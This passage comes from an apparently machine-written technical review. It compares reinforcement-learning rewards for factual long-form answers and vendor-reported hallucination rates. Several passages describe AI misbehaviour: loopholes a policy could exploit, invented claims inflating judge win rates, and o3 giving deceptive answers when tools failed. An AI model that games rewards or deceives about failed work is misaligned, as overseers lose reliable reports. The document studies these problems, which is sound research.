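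| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 61.2% | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 69.5% | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 69.6% | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced the most accurate model, with a FActScore of 69.6%, but LongWiki recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. The checklist reward alone kept recall high but barely improved accuracy. Its precision term helped little because the policy rarely contradicted the checklist even before training. In the main training run, that term started at 0.88.

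LongWiki recall stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 in all four versions with a recall weight of at least 1/4, while FActScore rose by more than 12 points. Recall collapsed only when its weight was zero. This looks more like a sudden drop than the steady trade-off the paper describes, in which recall falls as the truthfulness weight grows. The table has no version with a recall weight between zero and 1/4, so a weight of, say, 0.1 might have given more accuracy with little loss of recall.

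*From Refuse to Richness*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and Xiaomi, found the same tension with checklists from a different source, two frontier models that wrote the key points for each question. The grounding reward was 1 only if a judge found support for every factual sentence. The results below are for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences |
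|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Grounding, with Meta's detail and relevance terms | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Grounding and checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| Grounding, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Meta's two extra terms made the answers longer than the untrained model's but did not restore their coverage. This supports Baidu's choice to use a checklist for each question rather than a count of claims. Both rewards that combined grounding with a checklist improved support and coverage over the starting model, on Qwen3-4B and on an 8B Llama model. The fall to 9.7% under the checklist-only reward is less serious than it looks, because an answer with 36 factual sentences has more than twice as many chances to fail as one with 16. That difference alone could account for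 the whole drop.

Wang and colleagues used frontier models to write the checklists, so a checklist may include facts the policy never learned and can earn credit for only by guessing. KLCF's checklists contain only facts that the base model stated in at least one of its answers. This should reduce the incentive to guess, but the two studies' measures differ too much to confirm it.

### Win rates above 90%

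KLCF won between 94.6% and 96.2% of the LongFact comparisons against the three base models, and 97.6% against the instruction-tuned model. These win rates are suspect because the answers also became much longer. In the 14B run that started from the base model, responses grew from about 100 tokens to 700, while the thinking got shorter. Li and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to the recall reward.

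The win rates use AlpacaEval's standard prompt and are averaged over both orders of the two answers, but they are not adjusted for length. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that a model can raise its unadjusted AlpacaEval score just by writing more.

Newer evidence suggests that length alone may not affect GPT-4.1's verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models, including GPT-4.1, and found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict. It used a single set of instructions, so the result may not carry over to AlpacaEval's prompt. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias depends on the model family. Gemini Pro and a Llama model favored answers padded with extra text, GPT-4o was about neutral, and Claude favored the shorter answers. Every judge mostly chose the longer answer when it was complete and the shorter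 one was cut off.

KLCF's own figures also suggest that the judge, GPT-4.1, rewards coverage whether or not it is accurate. On Factory, the checklist-only and truthfulness-only models had the same recall, equivalent to about 16 supported claims per answer. Their average precision implies that the checklist-only model added about 43 unsupported claims per answer and the truthfulness-only model about 16. Yet GPT-4.1 preferred the checklist-only model's answers to the base model's 81.5% of the time, and the truthfulness-only model's only 15.3% of the time. The judge sees no evidence and is asked only which answer most people would prefer. A high win rate therefore shows that KLCF's answers look thorough, but not that the added material is true. On difficult questions, it may partly result from invented claims.

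### Errors that the base model already holds

Li and colleagues acknowledge that KLCF confines the policy to its internal knowledge. A fact that never appeared in the base model's answers cannot enter the checklist, however important it is, so the policy is not penalized for leaving it out.

The more serious risk is that training reinforces the base model's mistakes. The truthfulness model started as a copy of the same network, so it is likely to share the policy's errors, and it never checks a source that could correct them. Fine-tuning on refuted claims removes some of these errors, but the model still misclassifies about one claim in six on a balanced test. The fine-tuning data also excluded claims that Wikipedia could not settle, about 17% of the 14B model's total, which probably include many of the obscure details that models tend to make up. When the truthfulness model confidently classifies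 a false claim as true, GRPO makes answers containing that claim more likely, and the claim is rewarded again when it recurs in the next round. A search-based verifier also makes mistakes, but they don't depend on the policy's existing errors.

Precision rose at all three sizes when measured by final graders that did consult Wikipedia, which suggests that this did not dominate. Some false claims could still have become more frequent even as average precision rose. One way to check would be to count how often the policy repeats the refuted claims from the preparation stage before and after training.

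## Rewards that use the model's own confidence

KLCF's truthfulness model judges claims from memory, but Li and colleagues first trained it on claims they had checked against Wikipedia. The term "self-judging" is imprecise for such methods because it doesn't distinguish who judges a claim from what the judge can read. RLFH's policy judges its own answers with Wikipedia passages in the prompt, while Meta's reward uses a separate, larger model and search snippets.

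### Confidence with no fact-check behind it

Li and colleagues' baselines include two rewards that use only the model's own confidence. Self-Eval-P(True) uses P(True), the probability that a model answers "true" when asked whether a statement is true. Intuitor rewards answers that the policy writes with high certainty, meaning that a few possible next words hold most of the probability at each step. The table compares these two rewards with two others. "Base" is the raw 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and "distilled" is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Win rates compare each trained model with its own starting model.

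| Starting model | Reward | FActScore | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 46.8% | 0.614 | 0.685 | – |
| Base | Self-Eval-P(True) | 52.0% | 0.232 | 0.718 | 8.6% |
| Base | FActScore | 54.8% | 0.634 | 0.690 | 54.7% |
| Base | KLCF's truthfulness model alone | 69.6% | 0.633 | 0.793 | 36.8% |
| Distilled | None | 48.7% | 0.403 | 0.760 | – |
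| Distilled | Intuitor | 52.7% | 0.397 | 0.774 | 41.5% |

Both confidence rewards raised precision on every benchmark, so a model's confidence carries some information about truth even without outside checking. Self-Eval-P(True) gained five points of FActScore, but its answers lost many supported claims. With K = 64, its recall on LongFact corresponds to a fall from about 39 supported claims per answer to 15, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 6. The model therefore lost two supported claims for every unsupported one it removed, and GPT-4.1 preferred the base model's answers over 90% of the time.

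Intuitor changed the scores much less. Recall stayed within a point of its starting value on all three benchmarks that measure it, and precision rose by 0.8 to 4.8 points. Li and colleagues ran Intuitor with its original KL penalty of 0.05, but used no penalty when they trained the same model with their own reward. The penalty may have kept both gains and losses small.

When KLCF's truthfulness model was the only factual reward, it raised FActScore far more than Self-Eval-P(True) did and preserved recall on LongFact, but recall on LongWiki collapsed. The obvious difference is that KLCF's model was trained on checked claims, but this may not explain the whole gap, because the training improved its judgments only slightly. KLCF's reward also includes a score for general quality, and Li and colleagues give few details of how they ran Self-Eval-P(True).

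### A confidence score for every sentence

In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used an external fact-check to train the model's confidence itself. Their policy ends each sentence with a score from 0 to 10 for how certain it is that the sentence is correct. The scores are meant to warn readers about hallucinations, which the policy may still write as long as it scores them low.

The Cambridge team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It, a Google model, on questions from WildHallucinations. A supervised stage taught the format, and GRPO followed. During GRPO, a frozen copy of the starting model rates the accuracy of each sentence from 0 to 10, using Google results that come with the dataset. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the confidence reward for an answer with n sentences is

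$$r = \lambda \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where f is the accuracy rating, c is the policy's confidence, and λ and R_max are scaling constants. The logarithm punishes confident errors severely. In the code that the paper prints, which also stretches the reward and adds a small bonus for accuracy, a true sentence earns 33.1 with a score of 10 and 32.4 with a score of 9. A false sentence earns 17.2 with a score of 9 and −31.6 with a score of 10. Choosing 10 over 9 therefore pays only if the policy is more than 98% certain.

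Under the same code, a false sentence with a confidence score of 0 earns a reward of 31.6, almost as much as a true sentence with a score of 10. The policy therefore has little incentive to write fewer false sentences, and training did not lead it to do so. Llama's average accuracy on WildHallucinations was 0.72 before training and 0.73 after, and its answers shrank only from 134 words to 131. In principle, a policy could earn nearly the maximum reward by writing absurd claims and scoring them 0, but Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of this.

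The improvement was in the model's confidence. To compare methods fairly, the team had each one score the same fixed answers, then measured the correlation between its ranking of sentences and GPT-4o's fact-check, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The long-answer version of PopQA used here covers subjects such as cities, films and companies.

| Source of the confidence (Llama-3-8B) | WildHallucinations | Biography | PopQA |
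|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| P(True), after fine-tuning | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Agreement among several sampled answers | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC, supervised stage only | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

When an untrained 8-billion-parameter model is asked whether a sentence is true, its answer is close to useless. A reward based on that answer would be mostly noise, which may partly explain why Self-Eval-P(True) did badly. After training against a fact-check, the same model ranks its sentences about as well as the sampling method, which takes roughly 20 times as long.

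Zhang and colleagues also built DPO training data with two different judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B itself, giving both the same search results. When the trained policies scored their own answers, the correlation was 0.62 with GPT-4o's ratings and 0.60 with Llama's. A small judge that can read the evidence does nearly as well as a larger one, which agrees with the RLFH experiments, where even Vicuna-7B was a useful judge of its own claims.

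### Listing claims and dropping the doubtful ones

Unlike LoVeC, which leaves it to others to act on low scores, the system in *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) removes low-confidence claims itself. The policy reasons about the question, then lists atomic claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A filter removes every claim with a confidence below 0.8, and the model writes up the rest as an answer that shows the confidence beside each claim.

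Liu and Wang, at the University of Michigan, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Meta's training questions. Supervised training taught the format, with confidences that a larger model had corrected to match VeriScore's verdicts. A round of GRPO then rewarded lists that were relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning. For calibration, which means matching confidence to accuracy, they used DPO on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidences. The final round of GRPO rewarded accuracy:

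$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon)$$

Here z is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other, and ε is 0.6. A claim therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than a 60% chance of being supported, regardless of the other claims in the list. An answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 gets a reward of 5, and one twice as long with the same precision gets 10. An answer that fails the format or relevance checks gets −1. This creates an odd incentive to fail the checks on hard subjects, because a well-formed list with only 4 supported claims out of 10 gets −2. The updates skip the words and numbers that express confidence, so this round of training should not disturb the calibration.

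| After each stage | LongFact precision | Biography precision |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.5% | 45.7% |
| Supervised training | 85.1% | 51.5% |
| GRPO for usable claims | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| DPO for calibration | 89.8% | 64.7% |
| GRPO for accuracy | 90.2% | 65.9% |

The online accuracy reward added only 0.4 points on LongFact and 1.2 on biographies. On FactBench it added 1.9 points, after calibration had added 4.4. The calibration stage did not reward the policy for making more accurate claims, so it probably helped by giving the filter better confidence estimates.

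Liu and Wang's claim that their model scores 40% higher than Meta's trained model on biographies (65.9% against 47.1%) is unreliable, because they copied Meta's result from Meta's paper and the two teams' measurements don't match. The same untrained Llama scores 45.7% on biographies in Liu and Wang's study and 26% in Meta's. Relative to each study's starting model, Meta's model gained about 21 points on biographies and 19 on LongFact, while Liu and Wang's gained about 20 and 16. Liu and Wang also score their trained model on its own list of claims but the starting model on claims that VeriScore extracts from its prose, and they drop prompts for which the trained model repeatedly fails to produce a valid list.

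Liu and Wang measured detail by recall on FactRBench, which has reference claims for each question, and report that recall stayed close to the starting model's. They do not report claim counts. Raising ε to 1, where a supported claim scores 0 and an unsupported one scores −1, made the policy noticeably less informative.

Liu and Wang tried to train accuracy and calibration together by adding a term to the GRPO reward that penalizes the squared gap between confidence and correctness, but about 95% of the confidences then rose above 0.9. As training made most claims correct, the model could easily score well by giving every claim high confidence. The calibration term also failed to improve the ranking of claims when it was used alone under GRPO. Liu and Wang conclude that GRPO is poorly suited to calibration because it compares whole answers that contain different claims.

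This conclusion does not hold in general, because GRPO did improve confidence in LoVeC. LoVeC's reward depends very little on whether sentences are true, so differences in content affect it less. Its training run was also longer, at more than 5,600 steps. The shape of the penalty does not explain the different result, because LoVeC also worked with a squared penalty, though slightly less well.

### Marking the reasoning as reliable or unreliable

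*Only Say What You Know* applies the same idea to the chain of thought, but trains by imitation, without a reward. The untrained model reasons and answers, then VeriScore checks each reasoning step, which is labeled "reliable" or "unreliable". GPT-5 rewrites the answer so that it uses only the reliable steps and adds nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model learns to produce the labeled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

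This training raised average precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points on five models. In an ablation on Qwen3-14B, the untrained model's average F1@K was 67.5. Learning the labels while keeping the original answers gave 68.0, learning the rewritten answers without the labels gave 69.7, and learning both gave 73.1. Learning only the labels helped little because the doubtful material still reached the reader.

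The Qwen3 models' final answers became 56% to 63% shorter, though recall fell by at most about six points. Because recall is capped, it can miss a loss of detail in the longest answers. Shorter answers also tend to be more precise, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

### The VeriScore reward and Binary RAR, rerun

Average precision barely changed in the same paper's reruns of the two published rewards, but it changed more on single benchmarks. Each cell gives the change in precision, in points, first under the VeriScore reward and then under Binary RAR.

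| Model | AlpacaFact | Biography | FactBench | Factory | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9 / −0.2 | −3.3 / −3.1 | +2.1 / +1.5 | −3.4 / −3.5 | +5.9 / +4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.1 / +1.9 | −1.0 / −1.0 | +3.3 / +4.1 | −5.1 / +5.6 | +2.0 / +1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | +3.4 / +0.9 | +0.8 / 0.0 | +4.3 / +1.2 | −1.8 / −1.0 | +4.5 / +4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.5 / +3.7 | −3.8 / −3.0 | −0.5 / +0.6 | −9.3 / −10.7 | +1.4 / +0.5 |
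| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.5 / −0.2 | +2.8 / +3.0 | +1.9 / +2.4 | −8.8 / −8.1 | +3.1 / +1.4 |

Factory, the benchmark with the hardest questions, lowers the averages. Precision on Factory fell in nine of the ten runs. On the other four benchmarks, the VeriScore reward added an average of 1.6 points and Binary RAR added 1.2.

The next table adds recall and F1@K, averaged over the five benchmarks, and includes the paper's own method for comparison. Each cell gives recall, then F1@K, in percent.

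| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR | Labeled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.0 / 60.6 | 73.4 / 59.9 | 73.2 / 59.7 | 68.7 / 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.4 / 65.6 | 78.0 / 65.2 | 76.2 / 65.8 | 73.1 / 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.9 / 67.5 | 81.1 / 69.2 | 80.7 / 68.5 | 78.8 / 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.2 / 55.8 | 73.5 / 59.5 | 74.8 / 60.1 | 69.2 / 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.7 / 61.5 | 80.6 / 68.0 | 81.0 / 68.1 | 79.0 / 71.8 |

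With the two rewards, F1@K rose on the Llama models but showed little or no gain on the two smaller Qwen models, and it is doubtful that the rewards caused the Llama gains. Two such different rewards ought to produce different policies, yet on both Llama models their precision differs by less than two points on every benchmark. Recall also rose under the labeled-reasoning method, which uses neither reward. This suggests that the gains came from the preparatory reasoning stage that the trained Llama models shared. That explanation would also be consistent with the result on Factory, where Llama-3.1-8B's precision fell under the VeriScore reward while its recall rose by about 25 points.

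The Qwen models could already reason, so they give a cleaner test, and the rewards had very little effect on them. The paper gives Meta's formula but not the values of λ and μ, or the number of training steps for either reward. The reruns are therefore weak evidence that the rewards don't work, but better evidence that another team can't expect the published gains just from adding them to its own training.

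### A reward read from the model's activations

A model's internal activations may contain information about its errors that is missing from its answers when it is asked about them. A probe, a small classifier that reads those activations, may be able to extract this information. *Features as Rewards* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses probes to reward a policy for fixing doubtful claims, with one probe scoring retractions and another scoring corrections. The reward multiplies the probe's score by judgments of whether the text is legible and on topic, so a failure on any of the three removes most of the reward. The original model provides the activations for the probes and makes both text judgments, so the judge does not change along with the policy.

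The paper divides the reduction in hallucinations after 360 training steps into three parts: 10% from the policy hallucinating less in the first place, 35% from placing the retractions and corrections in the answer as the model writes it, and 13% from the fixes themselves. The parts add up to 58%, so they are probably percentage points that sum to the total reduction, not shares of it.

On that reading, only the 10 points resemble the goal of the other rewards, which is a model that makes fewer false claims unaided. The largest part of the gain depends on a monitor that runs alongside the model. According to the paper, the untrained model does about as well with the same monitor and inserted fixes, so the probes seem more valuable here as a detector than as a training signal.

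### Doubtful claims and confident errors

Confidence is most useful when the model has partial knowledge of the subject and is uncertain about the details. *Only Say What You Know* allows a comparison of better use of confidence with access to documents at answer time. The figures are F1@K in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on labeled reasoning | Untrained, with retrieved documents |
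|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | FAVA | 71.2 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | FAVA | 70.7 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | FAVA | 64.6 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Biography | 39.9 | 49.7 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Biography | 43.5 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biography | 48.2 | 61.1 | 81.3 |

On FAVA's general questions, learning to leave out doubtful material helped two of the three models at least as much as retrieved documents did. On biographies, the documents helped about three to five times as much as leaving out doubtful material. Documents both expose errors and supply facts the model never learned, so this gap reflects more than confident errors. But it does show that a model's own confidence is of little help when the model does not know the subject.

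Confident errors are a different problem, because low confidence can't be used to identify them. The LoVeC paper includes an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 US Supreme Court case on scientific testimony. The trained model generated a sentence claiming that the ruling made a court-appointed panel of scientific advisors responsible for evaluating expert evidence, and scored it 8 out of 10. The ruling gave that task to the trial judge, which the model stated correctly three sentences later with a score of 10. A filter that keeps sentences scored 8 or higher would keep both.

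A reward based only on the model's own confidence carries the same risk as KLCF's, that training reinforces false claims the model is confident in. Suppose the claims in an answer have an average estimated probability of 0.90, and the policy adds a false claim that the judge rates at 0.95 because it shares the policy's memory. The average rises, and GRPO reinforces the answer. A judge with a source that contradicts the claim would lower the reward.

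Calibration against an external fact-check reduces this risk by teaching the model which kinds of statement it tends to get wrong, but it does not correct each false belief. After Liu and Wang's full training, the model gave a supported claim on FactBench higher confidence than an unsupported one in about 67% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough for a filter to raise precision, but the model is still as confident in many false claims as in true ones.

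## What AI companies have reported for their released models

The experiments described so far used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the researchers could compare the same model before and after one kind of training. AI companies usually compare a new product with an older one, often in a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The companies' figures cover models that far more people use, but it is harder to tell from them why a result changed.

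### GPT-5 against o3

The most detailed figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI used LongFact questions about broad concepts and specific objects, and FActScore requests for biographies. Its older reasoning model o3, acting as the claim verifier, listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. It then checked them in batches of ten, with up to three web searches per claim, and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI tested the answering model with and without web search, and the verifier could search in both cases.

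The table shows the percentage of claims with errors, from OpenAI's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3, and the faster gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o.

| Model | Search | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
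| o3 | On | 4.5 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | On | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | Off | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Off | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| gpt-5-main | Off | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 |

OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3, and this holds in all six comparisons. But o3 was a weak baseline. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* gives o3's hallucination rate in an earlier OpenAI test as 33%, twice that of the older o1. Without search, GPT-4o made slightly fewer errors than gpt-5-thinking on both LongFact sets. On biographies, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was about a third lower than GPT-4o's, and gpt-5-main did slightly worse than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. Part of the fivefold improvement may therefore come from fixing a problem specific to o3, similar to the one Meta's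 team found in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. OpenAI gives no claim counts for these prompts, so differences in response length could also explain some of the gaps.

These rates are all far below those in the academic studies, probably in part because the standard is more lenient. OpenAI's verifier can mark a claim it fails to confirm as "unsure" instead of unsupported, and OpenAI does not say whether unsure claims count as errors. The 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking cannot be compared directly with the 45.8% that remained in Qwen3-8B's biographies after Binary RAR training.

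OpenAI also tested prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with search turned on. A grading model with web access checked the answers for major and minor errors. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports the results per claim and per answer, along with how detailed the answers were.

| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
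|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The reasoning model kept nearly all of o3's detail, so its accuracy gain did not come mainly from saying less. The faster model's claim error rate fell by 26%, but it also made 13% fewer correct claims, so shorter answers may explain more of its gain.

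Human reviewers agreed with the grading model on 75% of claims. If those claims were a random sample, the disagreements would outnumber the errors the grader found in any of the four models. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. That conclusion makes the large gap in error rates between o3 and gpt-5-thinking credible, but the exact rates are less certain.

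On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was much smaller. Without web access, o3 answered 46% of the questions wrongly and gpt-5-thinking 40%. The small reasoning model improved far more, from 75% wrong for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, because it declined to answer more often. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that the share of questions declined rose from 1% to 52%, while correct answers fell from 24% to 22%. For the October 2025 update of GPT-5, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company measured hallucination only with SimpleQA, and it refers readers to the original card for the longer tests.

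GPT-5 had low error rates on biographies but a higher one on scientific citations. In HumanProgress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, a researcher named Asai says that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of citations wrong when reviewing scientific literature. GPT-4o got about twice as many wrong.

### How to read Grok 4.1's threefold reduction

In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 and announced that it hallucinated about a third as often as its predecessor. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* reports that the hallucination rate without reasoning fell from 12.09% for Grok 4 Fast to 4.22%, apparently on prompts from real users, and that the error rate on FActScore fell from 9.89% to 2.97%. Moneyoval's *What makes Grok 4.1 three times more accurate than its predecessor* reports that the FActScore test used 500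 biography questions.

The first result can be described in several ways:

- The rate fell by 7.87 percentage points (12.09 − 4.22).
- It fell by 65% relative to where it started (7.87 / 12.09).
- The old rate was 2.9 times the new one (12.09 / 4.22), which xAI rounds to three.

If these are shares of claims, 100 claims would have contained about 12 errors before and four after. The biography result is a larger reduction in relative terms (70%) but a smaller one in percentage points (6.92). The choice of measure matters even more when models start from different error rates. Meta's reward lowered Llama's hallucination rate from 55.0% to 31.9%, a drop of 23 percentage points, or 42%. That is about three times xAI's gain in percentage points but a smaller gain in relative terms.

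Search may account for some of xAI's improvement. According to Moneyoval, Grok 4.1's non-reasoning mode now starts web searches automatically, depending on its internal confidence. A model can get a birth date right by looking it up, without having become better at judging its own memory.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) covers a different problem, deception. It uses MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model knowingly makes false statements. A model that sincerely "believes" a wrong date is not lying under this definition, so a low MASK score does not imply a low hallucination rate.

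### Anthropic's and Google's tests

An online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, describes separate tests for factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations", which presumably concern the material in the prompt. According to the summary, Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. This comparison covers only Anthropic's models, and readers can't work out from it what share of claims were wrong.

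Google built the FACTS Leaderboard, a four-part benchmark. One part tests whether a model can accurately summarize or answer questions about a supplied text. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that even the best models got facts wrong roughly a third of the time. This does not contradict GPT-5's 1% on biographies, because the tasks and scoring differ.

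OpenAI's own comparisons don't help much either. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI gave scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 on many benchmarks, but left their scores blank for its internal hallucination test.

### OpenAI's releases after GPT-5

OpenAI's later figures cover harder prompts, and many are available only as relative reductions. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives the figures for GPT-5.2. Claimer's *Public evidence library* gives those for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the August 2026 results.

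| New model | Compared with | Prompts | Change in wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Similar to ChatGPT conversations | 1.5% → 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | 52.5% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Conversations in which users had flagged an error | 37.3% fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy, user-flagged and high-stakes | About 60% lower rate on each set |
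| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | High-stakes | Over 60% lower rate |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fact-heavy and user-flagged | About 30% lower rate |

GPT-5.1 Thinking made errors in 1.5% of claims, up from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.2's error rate is therefore 47% lower than GPT-5.1 Thinking's but only 27% lower than GPT-5 Thinking's.

The test also changed. For gpt-5-thinking, the share of claims with errors fell from 4.5% in the August 2025 card to 1.1% in the figures published with GPT-5.2, while the share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A stricter or more lenient grader would probably have moved both rates in the same direction, so the new prompts may have drawn longer answers, with more claims that could be wrong.

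The later reductions can be combined only if both tests used the same prompts, the same grader and the same version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI updated in June. If they did, GPT-5.5 Instant's 52.5% cut in wrong claims on high-stakes prompts, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol's 60% cut in those that remained, would give a total reduction of 81%.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI again used a grading model with web access to look for errors, and reported error rates per claim and per answer. It chose prompts that tend to cause hallucinations, and warns that the rates do not represent ordinary use. In *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, van Weelie (2026) reports about 68% fewer answers with an error than GPT-5.5 Instant, and notes that OpenAI tuned the new Sol for shorter, more direct answers.

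Shorter answers could explain why the reduction in errors is larger per answer than per claim. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters and GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922, a drop of 21%. If the number of claims also fell by 21% and each claim was 60% less likely to be wrong, errors per answer would fall by 68%. The match with the reported reduction may be a coincidence, since the hallucination test uses different questions, but a model can lower its error rate per answer just by writing less. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores for length, but describes no such adjustment for hallucinations.

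OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports factuality only for conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It measures whether an answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol by both measures, especially at settings that allow very little reasoning. The card shows these results in a chart and doesn't give exact figures in the text. Shorter answers are less likely to explain the improvement here, because the two models' HealthBench answers were almost equally long (1,760 and 1,764 characters).

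The figures that drew the most attention come from a different test, an "internal hallucination benchmark" listed on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. The same page describes Astra as three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities. That is close to the ratio of the two scores, 2.9, so the benchmark most likely measures false claims about what the model can do rather than errors about people, places or events.

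That figure also changed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the scores had changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then returned to 4.2% and 12.2%. With the temporary scores, Astra's relative advantage was 79% instead of 66%, although the gap in percentage points was smaller. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, which is about as large as a 4% rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, objected that the system card barely describes the test and doesn't give the number of questions.

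### What the companies disclose about training

OpenAI has not said in these documents that it used a claim verifier as a reward. In the GPT-5 card, it says it trained the model to browse effectively for current information and to hallucinate less when relying on its own knowledge, but it does not explain how it pursued the second goal. The verifier that checked the LongFact answers could in principle provide a reward, since it already extracts claims and looks for evidence, but OpenAI describes using it only for testing.

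The same card gives more detail about other rewards. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, and used the score as a reward. It also gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks, for example with a search tool that returned only error codes, and rewarded the model for admitting it couldn't complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, o3 gave deceptive answers 61% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 11%. The reward for admitting failure addresses one kind of hallucination, inventing what a failed search would have found, but it does not check facts one by one.

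The later cards give less detail. The training section for GPT-5.6 describes the sources and filtering of its data, and the one for Astra adds a general account of reinforcement learning for reasoning, but neither mentions factuality. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which followed Astra in September 2026, use the same types of data and training.

xAI comes closest to describing a verifier reward. In a passage that OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1* quotes, the company explains that it used advanced reasoning models, working as agents, as reward models that evaluate answers on their own. An agent with a search tool could check claims while it does this. But xAI lists style, personality, helpfulness and alignment as the goals of this training, and factual accuracy is not among them. Çıtak (2025), in *Grok 4.1 arrives with free access*, reports that xAI credits "targeted training improvements" for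 the drop in hallucinations, which could mean almost anything. The summary of Anthropic's card is similarly general, calling the reduction of hallucinations a core training objective for Mythos Preview.

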